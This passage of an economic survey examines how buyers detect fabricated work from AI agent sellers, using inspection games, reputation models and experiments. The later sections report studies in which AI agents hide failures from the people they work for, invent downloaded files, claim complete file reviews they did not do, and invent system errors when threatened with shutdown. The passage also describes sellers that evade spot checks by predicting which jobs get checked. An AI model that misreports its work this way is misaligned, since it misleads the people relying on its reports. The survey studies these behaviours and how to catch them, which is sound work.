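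The inspection game suggests what that term should look like. When nearly everything is genuine, an inspection seldom finds a fabrication. When nearly everything is fabricated, the planner can refuse to buy, and it would inspect only to find a rare genuine summary and gain 2 cents. A perfect 1-cent inspection is worthwhile when fabrications make up between 10% and 50% of offers. The paper describes the upper end, where evaluators gain less from looking for work based on long learning as it becomes scarce, which speeds its disappearance.

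Whether a market recovers depends on whether sellers can start making an effort again. An operator can tell an AI seller to resume reading contracts as soon as planners inspect more often. In the market-selection model, producers can only enter or leave, and once those with long training leave, the market does not recover without outside help. This seems right for human experts, who take years to replace, but too pessimistic for sellers that only stopped making an effort.

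The paper sorts several fields by how far checking has broken down. In clinical medicine, doctors still review AI-written discharge summaries because mistakes could harm patients. In law, checking continues because courts have punished lawyers, the buyers of the AI's work, for filing invented citations. Academic publishing and software security are more exposed because there is too much to check. At the cURL software project, about 20% of the security reports submitted in 2025 were AI-generated, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. Content platforms are the most exposed because they reward clicks and watch time regardless of how the content was made.

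This ordering is an interpretation of other people's evidence, and the paper does not measure the inspection cost or the difference in value in any of these fields. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, is the source of the paper's figure that at least 50 of 300 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference contained invented citations that reviewers had missed. The inspection game would still predict such misses, because a reviewer who lets an invented citation through loses very little personally, even if it seriously harms later researchers.

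### Work that other buyers have refused

The inspection game leaves out what happens to rejected work. If sellers can offer it to someone else, later buyers face a worse selection, as in the single-sale model. Because of this, according to *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, adding more buyers or giving them better information can reduce their combined gain.

In its model, a seller visits buyers in random order and offers an asset at a fixed price until someone accepts. The asset is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and both are equally likely. Each buyer receives a private signal about the quality but does not know how many others have already refused.

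The paper's numerical example has two buyers, a price of 0.2 and signals that are right 80% of the time. Suppose each buyer accepts only after a good signal. A seller with a good asset always visits the first buyer and has a 20% chance of going on to the second, so it makes 1.2 visits on average. A seller with a bad asset makes 1.8. When a seller turns up, the chance that the asset is good is therefore 1.2 out of 3, or 40%, before the buyer looks at its signal. A good signal raises this to about 73%, while a bad one lowers it to 14%, which is too low to justify paying 0.2.

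A good asset then finds a buyer 96% of the time and a bad one 36% of the time. The buyers' combined expected gain is 0.348, compared with 0.3 if they accepted everything and 0.4 if they knew the quality. (Accepting everything is also an equilibrium in this example, since a refusal would then never have taken place.)

The paper's formula also gives the gain for larger markets. It is still 0.348 with three buyers, but it falls to 0.333 with five and 0.311 with ten, and approaches 0.3 as the number grows. A good asset almost always sells within the first few visits, so further buyers mainly give a bad asset more chances to fool someone. At a price of 0.6, the gain falls with every added buyer, from 0.10 with one to 0.02 with four, and then to zero. (The paper puts the end at four buyers, but its formula is still slightly positive there.)

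The effect of better information depends on which mistakes it removes. In the market with five buyers and a price of 0.2, two improved signals have opposite effects, though both are more informative than the original in the strict statistical sense. One never approves a bad asset but rejects a quarter of good ones, and it raises the combined gain from 0.333 to almost 0.4. The other never rejects a good asset but approves a quarter of bad ones, and it lowers the gain to 0.324. The difference arises because a mistaken acceptance is final, while a mistaken refusal does little harm when a good asset can be offered to several buyers, since another will probably take it.

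Buyers of reusable work should therefore prefer checks that rarely pass a fabrication, even if they reject some genuine work. The argument is weaker for the contract summary, which few other planners would want. It also depends on refusals being private, because buyers who could see how often others had rejected a report could take that into account.

### Whether checking will get cheaper too

In the inspection game, the share of output that sellers fabricate depends on the cost of checking relative to what the buyer stands to lose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that verification costs will fall more slowly than production costs, which would raise that ratio.

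The paper assumes that the cost of automating a task equals the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so this cost falls as either grows. It also assumes that the cost of verifying the result equals an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the result's quality becomes known, divided by the expert's experience. More experienced experts check faster but charge more. If the wage rises with experience to the power of 1.5, for example, an expert with four times the experience charges eight times as much per hour and takes a quarter of the time, so the check costs twice as much.

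Multiplying by the delay makes sense for a venture capital investment, where even an expert may have to wait years for the outcome. It probably overstates the cost of checking a contract summary, because a lawyer can compare the summary with the contract right away, even though a dispute may take years to arise. The paper does allow for work that is easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs.

The inspection game shows why it matters if AI lowers the cost of producing summaries more than the cost of inspecting them. Suppose AI cuts the cost of both genuine and fabricated summaries to a tenth, and competition cuts the price from 10 cents to 1. If an inspection still costs 1 cent, it costs as much as the planner could lose by accepting a fabrication. Nobody inspects, every seller fabricates, and the market collapses, even though a genuine summary now costs 0.6 cents to produce and is worth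 12. If the cost of inspection also falls to a tenth, planners still inspect half the time and 10% of summaries are still fabricated. Planners would also keep inspecting if relying on a bad summary could cost them much more than its price, as a misread indemnity well might.

AI can also do the checking, so the paper sets the cost of verification at the expert's cost or the AI's, whichever is lower. The AI's cost falls as computing power grows. But the paper argues that an AI checker tends to miss the errors that an AI producer makes, so more work passes inspection without being any better.

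Suppose an AI inspection costs 0.1 cents and catches 60% of fabrications. Planners would have to inspect about 83% of the time, but only 1.7% of summaries would be fabricated, far fewer than with a perfect inspection that costs 1 cent. An inspection that catches only 40% is of little use at any price, because even if planners inspected every summary, a fabricator would make an average of 5 cents and a genuine seller 4. In this example, an inspection must catch at least half of all fabrications to deter them.

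Planners might try to make up for a weak checker by running several. If their errors are independent, two checkers that each catch 40% of fabrications will together catch 64%, which is enough. If they miss exactly the same fabrications, ten checkers will catch no more than one does. If their errors partly overlap, adding checkers helps only up to a limit. Suppose half of all fabrications fool every checker, and each checker catches 80% of the rest. A single checker still catches 40% overall, but no number of them can catch more than 50%. Running several weak checkers is therefore generally enough only if their errors are sufficiently independent.

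The paper assumes the correlation rather than measuring it. How often AI and human judges catch fabrications is a separate empirical question. Even a high average detection rate would not show whether a second checker catches fabrications that the first one misses.

Correlated errors are probably a bigger problem for honest mistakes than for fabrications. If a model misreads which party indemnifies the other, a checker built on the same model may well misread it too. But if a seller fabricates a summary without opening the contract, a checker that opens it has information the seller lacked. This advantage disappears if the checker reads only the summary and judges how plausible it sounds. It also shrinks if the seller can run the same checker in advance and rewrite the summary until it passes. And if the planner buys the check from another AI seller, it can't be sure that seller opened the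 contract either.

### Random spot checks

A planner can also save money by checking only part of the work. Suppose a seller must break its summary into ten claims, each tied to a clause, and checking one claim costs 0.1 cents. A genuine summary gets every claim right, while a fabricated one gets four wrong. One random check catches the fabricated summary 40% of the time, which is not often enough to deter fabrication. Two checks catch it 67% of the time for 0.2 cents. In equilibrium, planners would spot-check three quarters of summaries, and about 3% would be fabricated. If a seller invented only one claim, two checks would catch it just 20% of the time.

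Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested a similar scheme with two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A trader proposed financial deals, and a risk manager approved or rejected them. The trader attached a short explanation and up to four claims in a fixed format, such as whether the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited each proposal with some probability, checking one to four of the claims against the simulation's true values. Quality meant whether an approved deal broke the limits. Each configuration ran for 200 episodes with each of five random seeds.

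About half the deals were borderline but within the limits. The risk manager approved more than 96% of these when the claims were attached. Without the claims, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. Much of this difference follows from the experiment's design, in which the risk manager was told to reject borderline proposals that lacked claims it could check.

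Bańka and Chudziak conclude that random audits deter misreporting and that checking one claim works about as well as checking all four. When the risk manager audited 30% of proposals and checked one claim, 0.6% of the approved deals broke the limits, compared with 1.0% when it checked all four. No proposal failed a one-claim audit. But the rate of approved deals that broke the limits was also below 1% in the main experiment without audits, so there was little misreporting to deter.

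Their deterrence condition also counts against this reading. Ignoring the small cost of writing explanations, misreporting has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches the gain from a bad approval divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. Detection must therefore be at least 33% likely with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, and at least 67% likely with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1. The audits covered only 30% of proposals, so a trader that maximised its payoff should have misreported in both cases. Yet bad approvals were 0.2% and 0.4%. Something other than the audits probably kept the trader honest, perhaps the model's training or the wording of its instructions.

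The audits were also perfect, because the simulation supplied the right answer to every claim. A planner that spot-checks a contract summary would have to read the clause correctly itself.

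## Theory of repeated sales: time horizons, reputation and sellers who adapt

A planner may discover only after paying that a seller invented a summary. By then the planner can't reject the work, but it can stop buying from that seller. The prospect of losing future sales can keep a seller honest even if the planner pays for every summary before checking it.

### What future sales are worth

As before, a summary sells for 10 cents and costs 6 cents to produce genuinely or 1 cent to fabricate. The planner now pays when it orders, so the seller earns 4 cents on a genuine summary and 9 cents on a fabricated one, a gain of 5 cents from each fabrication. Suppose the planner has a 25% chance of discovering each fabrication soon after the sale, and never buys from that seller again if it does. By fabricating, the seller risks losing the 4 cents it would earn on each future genuine sale.

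A cent earned on the next sale is worth less to the seller than a cent today, partly because there may be no next sale. The discount factor, δ, expresses this as a number between 0 and 1. Future genuine sales are worth 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ and so on, which adds up to 4δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well as fabrication when

0.25 × 4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 5.

This requires the discount factor δ to be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. A seller that does not discount the future must expect at least five further sales, because fabricating costs it an average of 1 cent on each. The threshold is the same if the seller would fabricate every summary until the planner catches it, because at δ = 5/6 this earns 24 cents on average, as much as honest work.

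In general, the number of further sales needed to deter fabrication is the gain from fabricating divided by the product of the profit on a genuine sale and the chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery | Further sales needed | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 125 | 0.99 |
| 0% | no number is enough | none is enough |

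Thin profits weaken the threat of losing future sales. If competition pushed the price down to 7 cents, a genuine sale would earn only 1 cent, and at a 25% chance of discovery the seller would need to expect 20 further sales, instead of five, for honesty to pay.

Only sales that the seller would lose count towards these totals. The seller loses only one planner's future orders, however busy it is, unless other buyers hear about the fabrication. They are less likely to hear about it because feedback in public registries is sparse.

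Late discovery also weakens the threat, because the seller can keep fabricating in the meantime. An error in an indemnity clause, for example, may go unnoticed for years. With a discount factor of 0.95, honest work is worth 80 cents in total. Fabricating every summary is worth about 31 cents if discovery is immediate, but about 81 cents if discovery takes eight further sales.

### A known last sale

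Now suppose both sides know that the tenth summary will be the last. The seller has no later sales to lose, so it will fabricate that summary. A planner that foresees this will not buy the tenth, which makes the ninth the last. The seller would then fabricate the ninth, so the planner refuses that one too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier summary, back to the first. No trade takes place, although both sides would have gained from ten honest sales.

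This argument works only if the planner thinks ahead. A simpler planner, which keeps buying until it catches a fabrication, would receive genuine work for the first seven sales. The seller would fabricate only the last three, because fabricating earlier would risk losing the chance to fabricate at the end.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) examines a famous version of this argument by the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store faces a series of possible rivals, one at a time. It can fight each rival that enters, at a cost to itself, or accept it. The store has no reason to fight the last rival, because there are no later ones to frighten off, so the last rival will enter whatever happened before. Fighting the second-to-last rival therefore can't deter the last one, so the store has no reason to fight that rival either, and the same reasoning applies to every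 earlier rival, back to the first.

Uncertainty about when trade will end can stop the unravelling. Suppose that after every sale there is a 5/6 chance of another. On average, five more sales then follow each one, and the seller never knows that it has reached the last. The chance of another sale takes the place of the discount factor, and 5/6 is just high enough to make honesty worthwhile. A fixed run of five further sales would not be enough, because both sides could count down to the end.

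Kreps and Wilson kept the known ending but made the rivals unsure what kind of store they faced. Most stores would lose by fighting, but a few might enjoy it. In one example, rivals initially think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting, and entering is worthwhile only if the store is less than 50% likely to fight. An ordinary store would then fight any early rival to keep later rivals unsure. Knowing this, rivals stay out until only three are left.

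How long the reputation lasts depends on the size of the initial doubt. By the same formula, a doubt of 1% would keep rivals out until six were left, whether the store faced 20 rivals or 2,000. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) explored the idea in a companion article with more institutional detail.

A similar calculation applies to contract summaries if the planner learns the quality of each one after paying. As before, the planner will buy without checking first only if the next summary is at least 5/6 likely to be genuine. Suppose a tenth of sellers would never fabricate. The others will imitate them until 13 sales are left, then start to fabricate some of the time. So the planner gets good work for most of a long relationship, even though most sellers are honest only because it earns them more.

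This relies on the planner seeing what the seller did, just as the rivals can see whether the store fought. A planner that discovers only a quarter of fabrications learns much less from a clean record. If nine sellers in ten fabricated everything, such a planner would need 14 clean sales from a seller to be 5/6 sure that the seller was honest.

### Resold answers

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) applies the theory of repeated sales to AI agents that buy answers from language models and resell them. Users can see which model each agent chooses and what price it sets, but not how much effort it then puts into checking each answer. Checking makes hallucinations (false answers or false claims to have done something) less likely. A user who receives a hallucinated answer notices it and leaves the market. A new user who knows nothing of the agent's past then arrives.

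An agent will check its answers only if

cost of checking ≤ δ × reduction in the chance of a hallucination × value of keeping the user.

If agents place no value on future business, they do no checking and compete only on their choice of model and its price. If they do value it, the price has to include a markup over cost, because an agent that only broke even would lose nothing when a user left. Competition does not remove this markup. Users should expect that an agent charging less will skip the checks.

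The paper's main result is that agents check more and charge more when a larger share of users are demanding users, who value accuracy more and lose more from a hallucination. In a numerical example, ordinary users gain 1 from a correct answer and lose 1.5 from a hallucinated one, while demanding users gain 3 and lose 10. Agents can use a cheap model that hallucinates 20% of the time or a more expensive one that hallucinates 13% of the time. They switch to the more expensive model when demanding users exceed about 26% of the market.

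Effort in the example stops rising at about 1.97. The paper's formulas imply that, at that level, an agent using the cheap model spends 0.49 on checking each answer and charges 0.87, of which 0.33 is markup. An ordinary user then gains almost nothing from buying. This probably explains the ceiling, since every user gets the same contract and more checking would drive ordinary users away. Iyidogan and Ozkes say the hallucination rate at this ceiling is below 2%, but their formula gives about 5% for the cheap model and 3% for the more expensive one.

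They conclude that fields such as law and medicine will get more thoroughly checked and more expensive answers. This conclusion holds only if users notice hallucinations, as they always do in the model. Lawyers may care more than most people about an error in a contract summary, but caring more does not help them find it. If they rarely find such errors, a seller has little reason to prevent them, however much its customers would pay for accuracy.

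The model also allows for honest mistakes, which make a good reputation less valuable. Even a careful agent at the ceiling loses about one user in 20 with each answer. Suppose that 90% of genuine contract summaries and 20% of fabricated ones are right, as in an earlier example, and that the planner discovers a quarter of the wrong ones. The planner would then drop a genuine seller after 2.5% of sales and a fabricator after 20%. The discount factor needed for honesty rises from 0.83 to 0.90.

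### Fabricators that adapt

A longer horizon cannot deter a non-adaptive fabricator, but a longer relationship gives the planner more chances to find it out.

Suppose a seller fakes half its summaries and the planner checks a random 10% of its purchases after paying. Each sale has a 5% chance of exposing the seller, so the planner first catches it after 20 sales on average. By then the seller has sold about ten fabrications and made 50 cents more than an honest seller would have. But about 36% of such sellers would, by chance, get through 20 sales uncaught.

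The planner's purchases still improve over time. Suppose half of all sellers are fabricators of this kind, the other half are honest, and the planner replaces any seller it catches with another picked at random. Fabrications make up 25% of its purchases at first, but the expected share falls to 15% after 20 sales and 2% after 100. The share falls because the planner keeps honest sellers and gradually drops fabricators, even though no seller changes its behaviour.

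An adaptive fabricator can fake just as much work without being caught. Suppose the planner saves effort by always checking summaries of the shortest contracts. A seller that notices this can read those contracts and invent summaries of the long ones. The planner still checks 10% of its purchases and the seller still fakes half its work, but every summary the planner checks is genuine. The planner may never catch this seller, and the seller's record looks better after each check.

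The seller's predictions do not have to be perfect. If the planner checks only 2% of the jobs that the seller chooses to fake, it will take 100 sales on average to catch the first fabrication. The horizon condition therefore depends on the chance of discovery for the jobs the seller fakes, which may be far below the planner's overall rate of checking. A planner can close this gap by waiting until the work has arrived and then choosing at random which jobs to check.

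A seller can also build up a good record and then exploit it. With a 25% chance of discovery and a profit of 4 cents per sale, each future sale that a seller expects offsets one cent of gain from fabrication. A seller that expects 50 more sales will not fabricate to gain 5 cents, but it would fabricate a long market report to save a dollar. It will also start to fabricate when it knows that its last sale is near. If a planner tests new sellers on small jobs and then gives large jobs to those that succeed, it has tested them only when they had little reason to cheat.

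### When a good reputation adds to the temptation

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller whose reputation determines how much business it receives. Reputation combines an average score with the depth of the record behind it, and a seller needs both to attract much business. In each round, an honest seller earns a fee on the business it handles and decides how much to spend on quality. A dishonest seller takes a share of the value entrusted to it, but damages its reputation and may have to start again under a new identity.

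A better reputation gives the seller more future fees to lose, but it also brings in more business to steal from. If reputations change slowly and the seller posts no deposit, temptation rises with reputation when

θ > f / (1 − β).

Here θ is the share of the business that the seller can take, f is the seller's fee as a share of the business, and β is the seller's discount factor. The right side is the value of the fees an honest seller earns in this round and every later one.

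In most of the paper's numerical work, a seller can take 70% of the business it handles or earn a fee of 6%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 times one round's business, so a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. At 0.9, they are worth only 0.6 times, and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. In that case, the paper's formula implies that a seller stays honest while its business is below about 45% of the maximum and cheats above that. Small sellers stay honest because they have little to take and starting again has a fixed cost.

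Faking a contract summary is less profitable than stealing a client's funds. The seller keeps 90% of the price if it fabricates the summary and 40% if it does the work, so the temptation to cheat would rise with reputation only at discount factors below about 0.56. That calculation assumes, as the model does, that cheating always damages the seller's reputation, but sellers of contract summaries often risk much less because buyers miss many fabrications.

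A deposit that the seller forfeits if it cheats can help. If the discount factor is 0.9 and tying up the money costs the seller 3% of the deposit each round, a deposit of more than about 14% of the business is enough for reputation to deter cheating again. But Gatta and colleagues also show that a larger deposit never leads an honest seller to spend more on quality and may lead it to spend less, because the deposit makes extra business less profitable. For contract summaries, somebody would still have to recognise a fabrication before the seller could forfeit the deposit.

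### New names, copies and updates

Reputation also fails if sellers can abandon theirs. The argument goes back to *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), which considers how cooperation changes when people can freely change their names online. In one of its examples, a woman claimed in an online support group to have an eating disorder. When the members discovered she was lying, she moved on to other groups with new stories.

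In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name. When players cannot change their names, they can all cooperate and punish only those who cheated in the previous round. This works as long as players stay for at least two rounds on average. When new names are free, a cheater can come back as a newcomer and escape punishment.

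If players instead agreed that everyone would stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheated, a single malicious player, or one who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for good. A sturdier arrangement requires newcomers to accept bad treatment from established players at first. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation. Honest newcomers must accept this treatment too, because cheats can return under new names.

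Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, describes how new names limit punishment. A seller can lose at most the lower of its reputation's value and the cost of replacing its identity. If a seller gains 5 cents by fabricating a contract summary and has a 25% chance of being discovered, a new name would have to cost at least 20 cents to deter it. If a new name costs less, expecting more sales does not deter the seller.

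A low introductory price would be a poor way to collect these dues. At 6 cents, an honest newcomer makes nothing on a summary, but a fabricator makes 5 cents, more than an established honest seller earns. An entry fee of 20 cents would work better, since a fabricator would have to pay it again for every new name. But an honest newcomer would need five sales to earn it back, and Friedman and Resnick point out that such fees keep some people out. They suggest giving each person one identifier per marketplace, not linked to their real name. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, because the operator can otherwise create as many agents as it likes.

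Xie's main model is about overcharging, but the incentives are similar. An AI pricing agent can offer a price that all buyers will accept or a higher one that only keen buyers will. If an offer exceeds a buying agent's limit and the buyer can trace it to a lasting identity, it damages the relationship and reduces later sales. Sellers that care enough about the future may therefore choose the lower price. Restraint that depends on future sales disappears if the seller is short-sighted or can reset its identity. In Xie's simpler model, which has a single pricing agent, restraint may also fail near the end of a relationship or when trust is already unlikely to recover.

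An operator can also shorten its horizon by running copies of an agent under different names. Suppose honesty is more profitable than cheating only if a seller expects at least 5 further sales, and the operator expects 50. If it divides them among 20 names, each name can expect only 2.5, so the operator would lose less by having a name exposed than it would gain by cheating. The copies can also give one another good ratings. Buyers could restore the longer horizon by holding every copy responsible for what any one of them did, but they would have to know which agents belong to the same operator.

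Model updates create a different problem. If buyers disregard a seller's record from before its latest update, a seller that knows when the next update is due can treat the sale before it as its last. If buyers still trust the old record, the operator can build that record with a good model and then switch to a cheap one. Xie lists model updates among the threats to a lasting reputation, along with easily obtained new identities, fake feedback and scores that sellers cannot carry between marketplaces.

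Sellers who cheat can be worse off starting again under a new name than keeping a damaged one. In the simulations by Gatta and colleagues, sellers generally cheat in fewer situations if they must start again than if they can keep the damaged name, because that name retains some of the depth of its record. But new identities in these simulations start with almost no business, and starting again would be less of a punishment if buyers trusted newcomers more readily.

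### When a longer horizon narrows the quality gap

A longer horizon narrows the quality gap if buyers discover some of the fabrications that sellers choose to make and can recognise those sellers afterwards. Adaptive sellers then have more to lose by fabricating, and buyers have more time to find and drop the sellers that do not adapt. If sellers can predict buyers' checks or easily change their names, a longer horizon may only give them more opportunities to fabricate.

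With a pure credence good, the number of future sales does not affect the seller's choice, but even a small chance of discovery would make it matter. If a lawyer checked one summary in a hundred, chosen at random after delivery, and always recognised a fabrication, a seller that expected more than 125 further sales would do better to read the contracts. The lawyer's time might cost far more than a 10-cent summary, but the planner would need it only once in a hundred purchases.

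Repeated trade can even widen the gap if buyers judge sellers by how plausible their work looks. Suppose, as in the single-sale model, that genuine summaries look wrong to the planner 20% of the time and fabricated ones 10% of the time. Half of all sellers fabricate everything and the rest are honest. If the planner drops a seller whenever a summary looks wrong and picks a replacement at random, it will drop honest sellers at twice the rate of fabricators. The expected share of fabrications in its purchases will rise from 50% towards 67%, and the sellers it has used longest will be the most likely to be fabricating.

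## Tests of individual agents: how often they fabricate and how often buyers notice

The examples so far used hypothetical fabricators and made-up probabilities that the planner would accept their work. Since late 2025, researchers have measured how often real agents report work they did not do, and how well AI systems and people detect it.

### When the task cannot be done

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 tasks that a problem in their environment, such as a broken tool, made impossible. The title borrows a term from management research for subordinates who hide failures from their superiors. An agent deceives in this sense if its final report makes the task look more successful than the record of its actions shows. An agent that guesses but says so counts as honest.

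The 11 models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and two Qwen3 models. GPT-5 also served as the judge.

| Obstacle | Counted as deceptive | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answers without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the information needed | Answers without mentioning the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
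| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the document | Does not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The document does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 58.4% | 0–82.5% |

(The last average comes from the paper's rates for each model, which do not quite match the 60.7% it prints.)

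In the download tasks, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real. They did this without disclosing it in 22% of cases when they had no download tool, and in about 45% when the document did not exist. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but usually labelled them as synthetic.

Many tasks in Guo and colleagues' study required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When they retested three models without that requirement, the rate of undisclosed failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A multiple-choice answer leaves little room to mention a broken tool, so the format explains part of the original rate. But a planner that feeds a summary into other software may well need a fixed format.

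Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems lowered the rates from 64–83% to 25–50%. A buyer could easily add such a line to its order. Removing the follow-up task, so that the agent only had to download the document, made agents somewhat more likely to report failures. Neither this change nor removing hints about the document's contents reduced how often agents invented files.

### When the task can be done

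An agent with a broken tool has no genuine work to sell, so an agent that could do the whole job but does only part of it is a closer match for the seller that skips the contract. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They used five file reviews: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing security, checking a cloud configuration and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files for each review fitted within every model's context window.

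An agent overclaims if its final response reports work that its own record shows it did not do. Software checked which files the agent had opened, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged what the agent claimed about them. The standard was lenient because seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it.

The 12 models included Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models from the GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% contained an explicit claim that the review was complete, and another 27.5% omitted any mention of the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues classify both kinds as misleading. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 10% of Grok 4.6's incomplete reviews contained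 a false claim, but 66% omitted any mention of the unopened files.

Suppose a buyer goes by appearances and rejects the 152 reviews that honestly admit a gap. It would accept the other 988 of the 1,140 reviews, and 63% of those would be misleading, compared with 55% of all the reviews on offer.

The accepted reviews would also be worse than they looked. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The comparison pools all five reviews, so some of the difference may arise because harder reviews were more often left incomplete. Partly fabricated reviews still found about 42% of the defects, so the simple model understates their value by treating fabricated work as worthless.

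Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents led them to open more files. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. Within each family, more capable models were no more likely to disclose gaps in their reviews.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to ordinary work. They made the reviews demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

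Agents that write research papers often fail stricter integrity checks. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each attempted follow-up studies to 15 recent scientific papers. GPT-6 Astra graded the results, checking among other things whether the reported values came from recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), 21 of the 135 papers passed every integrity check. The agent running GPT-6 Astra produced 11 of those 21, possibly because its work was better or because the grader favoured its own model's work. A careless mismatch between text and code also fails, so a failed check does not prove fabrication.

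### An invented excuse

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a deployment test of a banking agent running on GPT-4o. When a user threatened to shut the agent down unless it gave him information, it made up an excuse, replying with technical error messages that no system had produced. It went back to normal when the user changed his approach.

The J.P. Morgan researchers then simulated bank agents, again on GPT-4o, with another language model playing a frustrated customer. They blocked the customer's request and gradually removed the agent's honest ways of dealing with it, such as stepping out of character or blaming a policy. In 360 turns with the honest options still open, the agent never invented a system failure, even when its instructions hinted at doing so. It invented system failures in six of eight longer sessions with more options closed.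 For instance, it blamed a delayed handover to a billing module that its instructions never mentioned.

The agent used the correct account data if it received the data before fabricating anything, but ignored it after inventing several explanations. This finding rests on six single trials. The whole study tested one older model in conditions designed to pressure it, so it shows that an agent can behave this way but does not measure how often deployed agents do.

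A seller that offers only an excuse earns nothing if the buyer pays only after accepting a result. When the buyer pays first, as often happens under x402, the seller might keep the money by convincingly reporting a timeout.

### Inability, error and deception

All these agents gave false accounts of their work, but they did not necessarily have evidence that the accounts were false. An agent may be unable to do a task, may do it wrongly, or may report success despite having evidence that it failed. Guo and colleagues found examples of this last kind in the agents' logs. In one, an agent recorded that it had found no dose for a medicine and then gave a specific dose.

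Other cases are harder to classify. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a language model searched documents for planted errors. When given large batches, it returned invented findings in the requested table, with page numbers and supposed quotations. These findings matched the style of the planted errors, which suggests that the model was fitting its answer to what the reader seemed to want. It is unclear whether the model had any internal indication that the findings were false.

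The table would mislead its recipient whether or not the seller meant to deceive. A buyer's chance of accepting a piece of work depends on how it looks, so the seller's intent doesn't affect a single sale. The definition used by Smyth and colleagues is therefore useful for studying markets, because it is based on comparing the claim with the record, regardless of intent.

It matters more whether the seller could have done the work, because sellers that can't do it call for different remedies from sellers that can but don't. The agents with broken tools could not have done the work, while those in the file reviews could. Intent matters here only because it helps predict whether the seller would respond to a check or a bonus. A penalty won't stop an agent from honestly misreading a clause, though it might lead the agent's operator to choose a better model.

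The operator can also profit from fabrication that the agent does not intend. If an operator learns that its agent skips files but claims to have reviewed them all, and keeps it running because customers are satisfied, the moral hazard lies with the operator.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded the appearance of completion, though they did not test this explanation. A grader that sees only the final report may rate one presented as complete above one that admits a gap. The grader would then have the same problem as the planner, and training would select agents for plausibility before they reached the market. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it later trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. Training against deception may not carry over well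 from one situation to another. GPT-5, whose training included such measures, never hid a failed download in tests by Guo and colleagues when the document did not exist, but it answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of tasks with a broken reading tool. The later GPT-5.6 models misled in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

### How AI buyers choose among offers

Bansal and colleagues built a simulated marketplace in which AI agents acting for customers ordered restaurant meals or contractors' services from agents acting for businesses. An order had value only if it included every item and amenity the customer wanted, and consumer welfare was that value minus the price. The buyers ran on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models.

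When shown only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost as well as possible. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

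The buyers also chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. The order of the search results mattered much less for the leading models. Bansal and colleagues point out that taking the first proposal rewards fast replies over better offers. This could favour fabricators in a market where sellers submit finished work, because a seller that does not read the contract can answer sooner. The experiment did not test this, because its proposals were offers to supply a meal or a service, not completed work.

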